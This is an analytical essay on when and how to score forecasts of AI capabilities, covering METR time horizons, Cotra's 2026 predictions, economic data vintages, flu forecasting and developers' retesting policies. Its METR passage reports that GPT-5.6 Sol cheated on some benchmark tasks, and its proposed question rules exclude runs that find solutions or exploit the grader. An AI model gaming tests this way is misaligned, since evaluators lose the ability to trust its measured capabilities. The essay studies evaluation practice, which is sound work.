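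The date mattered because the experts' risk estimates depended on it. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. The 1.5% estimate assumed a test in early 2026, but o3 met the condition about a year earlier. An expert who still quoted 0.3% after April 2025 was relying on a condition that no longer held.

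The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later found an error in the opposite direction. Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helped people with practical laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected a success rate of 27% for people with a model's help, but the trial found 5%. A model can match expert virologists on a written test and still be of little use to a beginner in the laboratory. The participants did their own elicitation, typing questions and acting on the answers. Better training might have raised the 5%, but the trial can't show by how much.

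### A time horizon of 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by 31 December. Her median was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40, a level she thought METR might not be able to measure. The longest horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5.

Even that starting point was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the time-horizon study's main authors wrote for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Changing how METR averages the times of several people on one task could alone raise the estimate by about 25%.

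Two weeks after the forecast, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks to the test set, removed 15 and updated 53. This raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31. METR then recalculated the horizons of models that hadn't changed.

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
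| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of these changes come from the tasks and from chance. METR also switched the software that runs its tests, and on the old tasks this alone lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes and GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. METR took this as evidence that those two models were somewhat sensitive to their scaffold. On the new tasks, the choice of software made almost no difference.

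Older models went down and newer ones went up, so the trend became steeper. If a horizon h₀ doubles every D days, then after t days it is:

H = h₀ · 2^(t/D)

From Opus 4.5's release in November 2025 to the end of 2026 is about 396 days. The projection depends heavily on the task set and on the years used to fit the trend:

| Trend | Doubling time | Starting horizon | Projection for the end of 2026 |
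|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, since 2019 | 195.8 days | 4.8 hours | 20 hours |
| Old tasks, since 2023 | 165.3 days | 4.8 hours | 25 hours |
| New tasks, since 2023 | 130.8 days | 5.3 hours | 43 hours |
| Old tasks, since 2024 | 108.9 days | 4.8 hours | 60 hours |
| New tasks, since 2024 | 88.6 days | 5.3 hours | 118 hours |

Cotra saw that the longest trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 because recent progress might be faster. A similar forecast based on the new task set would have been well above 24 hours. But the choice of years matters even more, since forecasts from the old tasks alone can range from 20 to 60 hours depending on which years are used.

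In February, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes. On 3 March, it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20% and Opus 4.6's to about 12 hours. Cotra's median forecast implied about 2.3 doublings over the year, and Opus 4.6 accounted for more than one of them within weeks. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

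She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She had more direct evidence from METR's task set, which included 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Elicitation probably contributed little to this rise, since METR had found a few weeks earlier that commercial scaffolds gave no significant gain.

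In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and says that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, so METR could no longer reliably measure the range needed to score it.

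In June, according to Metavert, METR said it couldn't produce a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

The range is so wide because the success curve is nearly flat for long tasks. METR's first figures for Opus 4.6 put the 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and the 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes, which implies a slope β of about 0.53. With that slope, a model that succeeds on 40% of 16-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of about 7 hours. The horizon rises to about 34 hours at 60% success and about 221 hours at 80%. With only five tasks of that length, regrading one changes the success rate by 20 points. The real fit uses all 228 tasks, so regrading one moves it much less, but cheating on many tasks can move it a long way.

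These figures leave a judge with three possible answers to Cotra's question:

| Treatment of GPT-5.6 Sol | Longest horizon | Compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out, or use 11.3 hours | At least 16 hours, from Mythos Preview | Could be on either side of the 24-hour median |
| Use 71 hours | 71 hours | Above the 80th percentile of about 40 hours |
| Use the highest figure | More than 270 hours | Far above anything in the stated range |

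She gave about a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed 40 hours. Her Brier score on that question would be 0.04 if the judge left Sol out and counted Mythos Preview as 16 hours, and 0.64 if the judge used 71 hours. The difference depends on whether a solution that breaks the rules counts as a success, not on new models or better scaffolds.

Her question was also about the longest horizon METR would *report*. METR says its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models, and it hadn't published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3 when it added Mythos Preview. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, because staff must choose a scaffold, run each task six times and check suspicious runs for cheating. A model released in December 2026 might therefore miss the deadline, however capable it was.

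Some of Cotra's other January forecasts specified the permitted setup, which made them easier to score. She gave about an 80% chance that an AI would match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or a game of similar difficulty, without fine-tuning for the game and with little help from its scaffold. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (August 2026), she counted this as achieved. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished one Pokémon game in May, after about 112,000 steps, and Claude Fable had finished another in June, in about 50 hours.

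Organising a child's birthday party, which she had also put at about 80%, was harder to judge. She marked the prediction "unclear" because she thought agents might already manage it with a better scaffold and more money than anyone would want to spend on a child's party. In January, she had allowed roughly the budget that a person would charge for the job. She had expected the exact amount to matter little because she thought an AI would either fail at any realistic price or succeed very cheaply.

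## When to score a prediction

Judges who correct a record afterwards have to guess how often tests miss abilities. They can avoid much of that guesswork by deciding, before anyone makes a forecast, when to score it and against which result. They can score it at release, after a fixed delay, on the best result published by a set date, under a test procedure named in advance, or once at release and again later.

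To compare these rules, we can add dates to the invented case of Ana and Ben, who gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 that a model can pass 50% on a benchmark. The model comes out on 1 March 2027 with a release score of 41%. On 1 July a team that allows more tokens gets 48%, and on 1 November the same checkpoint scores 57% with a better scaffold. The question might also have named a procedure, such as one open-source scaffold with 10 million tokens and one attempt per task. The model scores 46% under that procedure whenever anyone runs it.

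| Rule | Result that counts | Verdict | Ana's Brier score | Ben's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at release | 41% | No | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Score six months after release | 48% | No | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Score twelve months after release | 57% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Best published score by 31 December 2027 | 57% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Named procedure | 46% | No | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Score at release and again after twelve months | 41%, then 57% | No, then yes | 0.64, then 0.04 | 0.09, then 0.49 |

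The rules give different answers only when the threshold is between the release score and the best result anyone reached in the first year. With a threshold of 40%, every rule would have given "yes", and with 60%, every rule would have given "no".

### Scoring at release

Scoring at release suits a forecast of the release score. An investor who wants to know what score a company will announce on launch day doesn't need to know what score someone gets from the model eight months later.

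Economists face a similar problem when scoring forecasts, because governments publish an early figure for economic growth and revise it as more data arrive. Economists call each dated version a vintage. Croushore (2005), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, says that if Wall Street forecasters are trying to predict the first published figure, a judge should score them against that figure.

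Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, measured how much the choice of data vintage affects a forecasting record. In this survey, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks economists every quarter to predict output, inflation and other US figures. Stark compared the forecasts from 1985 to 2007 with five vintages of the actual figures. The table shows the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared miss) for forecasts of output growth in the current quarter.

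| Vintage that counts as the actual figure | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| First release | 1.40 |
| One quarter later | 1.68 |
| Five quarters later | 1.84 |
| Nine quarters later | 1.87 |
| Latest available in 2010 | 1.92 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, but their errors for output growth look about a quarter smaller against the first release than against the figures from nine quarters later. Stark concludes that forecasters predict early releases of output growth better than later ones. The same pattern doesn't hold for inflation, where the error stayed between 0.83 and 0.86 points in every vintage, or for consumer spending, where the error generally fell as the data improved.

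Capability forecasts have a worse problem, because later elicitation nearly always moves scores upwards, so scoring at release favours Ben.

The rule also needs to name a tester, since independent results can arrive long after a launch. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its time-horizon page on 19 December 2025, the month after the model came out. It did not add Gemini 3 Pro, another model from late 2025, until 3 February 2026.

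### Waiting a fixed time

Scoring predictions at a fixed delay after a model's release gives evaluators as much time to find out what a November model can do as a March one. Economists also use this rule. Croushore describes experiments that he and Stark ran with several versions of the actual figure, including the one available a year after the period in question. It is hard to find a capability forecaster who has adopted the rule.

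Stark's errors suggest waiting to score a prediction until the figures mostly stop changing. The error grew by 0.28 points in the first quarter after release, by 0.16 over the next year and by 0.03 over the year after that, so waiting longer than about 15 months changed little. Capability forecasters could do the same calculation if somebody recorded the best published scores of many models at 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. For now they have a few dated cases, such as GPT-4's gain on HumanEval, which took seven months and would have been missed with a six-month delay but not a twelve-month one.

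There is reason to delay scoring influenza forecasts, because the data used to score them change after publication. Each week, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness, then revises it as late reports come in from clinics. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* gives an example from one region in a week of January 2015, for which the CDC first reported 6.2%, revised it to 5.6% a week later, and finally settled on 5.0%. According to *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends*, first estimates can change by up to 25% in either direction and revisions can continue for 40 weeks, so a judge who waits that long can expect a stable answer.

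For AI, a long wait makes the feedback less useful. AISI estimated that time horizons in cybersecurity were doubling every 4.7 months, and at that rate the best models' horizon would grow about sixfold in a year. By the time a forecaster learned of a mistake, most of the models concerned would be out of date.

Models given the same amount of time also don't receive the same effort, since popular ones attract far more attempts than obscure ones. The developer may withdraw the checkpoint before the year ends, after which outsiders can't test it.

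### Closing on a calendar date

Questions about the best result from any model need a calendar date for scoring because there is no single release to count from. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence all close at 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December.

The CDC did something similar in its yearly flu forecasting challenge. McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, scored 14 models from 11 teams against the figures published on 22 July 2016. The national peak had come in March, a little over four months earlier, so some figures may still have been revised later. But the teams had their results that summer, in time to learn from them before the next season.

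A shared closing date gives some cases more time than others. *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* took its figures for five flu seasons from the data issued on 2 March 2018. By then the clinics' reports for the oldest season had had nearly five years to settle, and those for the newest about ten months. If Ana and Ben's model had come out on 1 October 2027 and improved at the same pace, it would have had only three months before 31 December. Its best score by that date would still have been 41%, which would have changed the verdict to "no".

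Moving a question's closing date by a few days can also change the answer. On 13 December 2024, Cotra registered a forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark when the best score was about 2%. About a week later, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score to about 24%. A question about the best score of 2024 could have had a very different answer if it had closed on 31 December instead of 15 December.

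Publication delays cause a similar problem. METR publishes a time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate, and it warns that this may be long after the measurement began. A judge can allow for this by accepting results that testers obtained by the deadline and published within, say, 60 days. Land's ARC-AGI-2 system would have counted under that rule, because ARC Prize announced it 50 days after he submitted it.

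### Naming the procedure in advance

If the question names the scaffold, tools, budget and number of attempts, nobody can dispute afterwards whether the testers tried hard enough. Anyone can run the test soon after a model's release and repeat it for the next model, so fixing the setup in the question is the best rule for comparing models.

METR's time horizons come close to using a fully fixed test procedure, but METR staff choose a scaffold for each model and adjust it to remove spurious failures. A question about METR's figure therefore specifies who runs the test and on which tasks, but not the whole procedure. ARC Prize's Standard harness is stricter, and GPT-6 Astra scored at least 36 points lower with it than with a harness that kept a fuller record of play.

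A strict procedure can measure the wrong thing. Under the procedure in the example, Ana's forecast stays wrong even though the model passed 50% with another scaffold. A strict procedure works best when people care about performance under that procedure, for example because it matches how a company will use the model.

The procedure can also disappear before the question closes. In 1996 the US government switched from fixed weights to chain weighting when adjusting output for prices. Croushore says that just before the change, forecasters were still predicting fixed-weight figures because nobody yet knew how to judge the new ones. The government would never publish a fixed-weight figure for the period they were forecasting. One remedy he lists is to treat the last vintage of the data published before such a change as the actual figure.

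Cotra had the same problem with her forecast of METR's time horizon, which METR recalculated on a new set of tasks two weeks later. She had expected new tasks and decided not to think too hard about their effect. She also predicted that Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would reach 169 by the end of 2026. The index combined 37 benchmarks at the time, and Epoch can add more. Croushore's remedy would mean scoring her on the old tasks and the original 37 benchmarks, which is possible only if someone keeps running them on new models.

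Another of her questions is whether an AI will win at Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game that was about to come out, as often as a top player. If the AI turns out to have learned from guides to the game during pre-training, the question will instead be about a similarly complicated game released later.

### Scoring twice

A judge can also score every prediction at release and again later, keeping both results. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* does this with five versions of each outcome. It lists them next to the forecasts, so readers can subtract a forecast from whichever version they prefer.

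The early score gives forecasters quick feedback, and the later one gives them a fairer verdict. The difference between the two shows how much the release test missed, which in the example was at least 16 points if the question allowed the later methods. Over many questions, the changed verdicts would help a judge estimate the missed-detection rate.

Keeping old results also makes it possible to test forecasting methods fairly. Croushore and Stark found that researchers were claiming to beat the Philadelphia survey with new models, but had tested those models on data that governments had revised many times and that the survey's forecasters had never seen. Croushore and Stark therefore collected the official figures as they stood at each date. The collection now begins in November 1965, and *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2000) calls its dated versions "vintages", or snapshots.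 In *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2002), Stark and Croushore warn that errors can be "deceptively lower" when a researcher uses the latest data.

Croushore's best example is the index of leading indicators, which the US Commerce Department published to give early warning of recessions. In the September 1974 vintage, the index was still rising fairly steadily ten months after a recession had begun. The department then changed how it calculated the index, and in the December 1989 vintage the figures for the same months predict the recession well.

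Someone who tests a method for predicting AI progress could make a mistake by using today's best scores for old models, because those scores include gains from scaffolds that nobody had built at the time. A fair test needs each score as it stood on the date of the imagined forecast, along with the scaffold and budget used to get it. Leaderboards that replace old entries with better ones lose this information.

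Keeping two scores lets a forecaster quote the more flattering one. This matters less in economics, because Stark found that revisions seldom changed whether the survey beat simple statistical models, even when they changed the size of its errors. Ana and Ben swap places depending on which score is used, so the judge has to say in advance which one decides the ranking.

### Can a bullish prediction ever fail?

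A serious objection to waiting is that someone may always find a better way to use a model, so the claim that it can pass 50% can never turn out to be false. A forecaster who always predicts success is then either scored as correct or not yet scored.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that somebody gets an old model past the threshold. The model then has about a 22% chance of passing within a year, 70% within five years and 91% within ten. If the question has no closing date, the best forecast approaches 100%, even for a model that would probably fail for years.

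Scoring open-ended questions only as they resolve can make forecasters' records misleading. Suppose 4 of 20 such questions resolve "yes" in the first year and 16 stay open. On the four resolved questions, a forecaster who gave every question a probability of 0.9 has an average Brier score of 0.01, while one who gave every question 0.2 averages 0.64. If the judge instead closes all 20 questions at the end of the year and counts the other 16 as "no", the averages become 0.65 and 0.16. The second forecaster's 0.2 matched the share of questions that resolved "yes" in the first year, but that forecaster scores much worse when the open questions are left out.

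Flu forecasters can wait for revised data without this problem because the doctor visits being counted have already happened, so late reports bring the estimate closer to a fixed number. Revisions can also raise or lower the estimate. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* reports that early figures tend to be too low near the start of a season and too high near its end.

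Most revisions to economic data come early, but Croushore says governments may keep revising a figure forever, because they also change their definitions and methods. In his data, US growth for the first quarter of 1977 was 5.2% when first published, as high as 9.6% in vintages from 1981 and 1982, and 4.9% in the most recent ones he had, from around 2004. Economists choose a vintage and state which one they used, and capability forecasters can do the same.

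Other scoring practices work less well for AI capability. In the 2015–16 flu challenge, the CDC counted forecasts within a set range of the reported value as correct, so that small revisions would matter less. Such a margin can absorb small errors in either direction, but it would have to be 16 points wide to cover the later gain in Ana and Ben's example, and would then accept nearly any sensible forecast.

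Statistical agencies also revise their figures as part of their job, whether or not anyone is interested in a particular quarter, but nobody is responsible for continuing to test an old model.

The objection is right about open-ended questions, but setting a closing date answers most of it. The question becomes whether anyone will show the ability by that date, so Ana can lose. A forecaster who expects gains to continue for years can give several dated forecasts, such as 0.5 for March 2028 and 0.8 for March 2030, and both can fail.

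Besides a closing date, the question needs to state the permitted methods, the most a tester may spend and a minimum effort, since a "no" means little if nobody tried. The judge could run the best public scaffolds shortly before that date. For tasks that are too expensive to test, Cotra's solution is to rely on friends who know current systems well. The answer then depends on their opinion, but that may be better than treating an untested ability as absent.

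A judge can also treat an early score below the threshold as a lower bound. With a release score of 41%, the question of whether the model reaches 50% would then stay open until its closing date.

This creates the same distortion as the 20 open-ended questions, because a question can resolve "yes" early but can resolve "no" only at the closing date. The judge can announce an early "yes" at once but should wait for the closing date before adding it to anyone's track record.

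If the answer is "no", Ana's prediction was wrong, because the question was about what people would show within stated limits. She may still be right that the model would have passed with more work. Testers can estimate that capability ceiling in other ways.

### How often developers plan to look again

AI developers also have to decide when to retest a model they have already released, because it may come closer to a dangerous ability as people find better ways to use it. They state in their safety policies when they will do so.

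Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, so older models stay under review even when no new ones come out. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days to publish one.

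The reports have to include evaluation results for every model they cover, but the policy doesn't explicitly require new tests with better scaffolds. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the commitment to these reports as new in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. The policy began in September 2023.

Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It does another full assessment of a later version if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs much better, and if Google thinks the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide whether a new assessment is needed, it tests various checkpoints after post-training runs. It may test more often if progress is faster than expected.

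Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, since replaced, set clearer intervals. Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms into one number. The tests also had to include a safety margin, so that a model would trigger a warning before it came within one interval of a dangerous level.

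| Policy | Status | When the developer looks again |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Current since July 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, plus separate analyses of certain new models |
| Google, version 3.1 | Published April 2026 | Before first external release, then after significant changes in a model's abilities |
| Google, version 1.0 | History | Aimed for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |

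These intervals fit new checkpoints better than new scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. By that estimate, a single new technique could use up nearly all of Google's sixfold interval without any change to the weights. Version 1.0 partly allowed for this by counting abilities that a model would gain from any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding. The current version says Google's tests aim to use suitable scaffolds and run-time compute, but warns that others may put much more effort into elicitation than Google puts into assessing risk.

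Developers can protect themselves with a margin because a false alarm leads only to some extra precautions. A judge has to say "yes" or "no", and a margin would produce wrong answers. The three-to-six-month interval is still a sensible time to recheck an open question, but twelve months is a safer choice for the final verdict because at least one large gain took seven months.

### Wording for one prediction

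The wording below would suit Ana and Ben's question, and combines a provisional score, a closing date, upper limits on effort and a minimum effort. The November result of 57% would count only if the scaffold stayed within the token limit and the model averaged more than 50% over at least three complete runs. The limit is in tokens because a dollar limit would loosen whenever the model's price fell.

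Will checkpoint M-1, released on 1 March 2027, solve more than 50% of the 500 tasks in version 2 of Benchmark B, in a valid result obtained by 1 March 2028?

1. Testers may use any prompt, tool or scaffold, but they may not change the model's weights. No other language model may write, edit or choose answers, and no program may answer a task without the checkpoint.
2. The system may use up to 50 million tokens per task. This total includes failed attempts and the work of any extra copies of the checkpoint.
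3. The system submits one answer per task, without access to the solutions or the grader. The score is the average of at least three complete runs, and the tester must report every complete run.
4. Testers must publish the score, scaffold and settings, and give the judge the full transcripts, by 30 April 2028. The judge rejects any run in which the system found the solutions or exploited the grader.
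5. On 1 April 2027, the judge records a provisional "yes" or "no" from the best valid result so far. A provisional "no" leaves the question open.
6. If there is no valid "yes" by 1 January 2028, the judge tests the checkpoint with the three highest-scoring public scaffolds that meet these rules, using the full token limit. If the developer has already withdrawn the checkpoint, the judge relies on results obtained before then.
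7. If the maintainers of Benchmark B change the tasks or the grading, version 2 still decides the question.
8. The judge announces the final answer on 31 May 2028, and later results don't change it. Each forecaster's record shows both the provisional and the final Brier score, and only the final one counts towards rankings.
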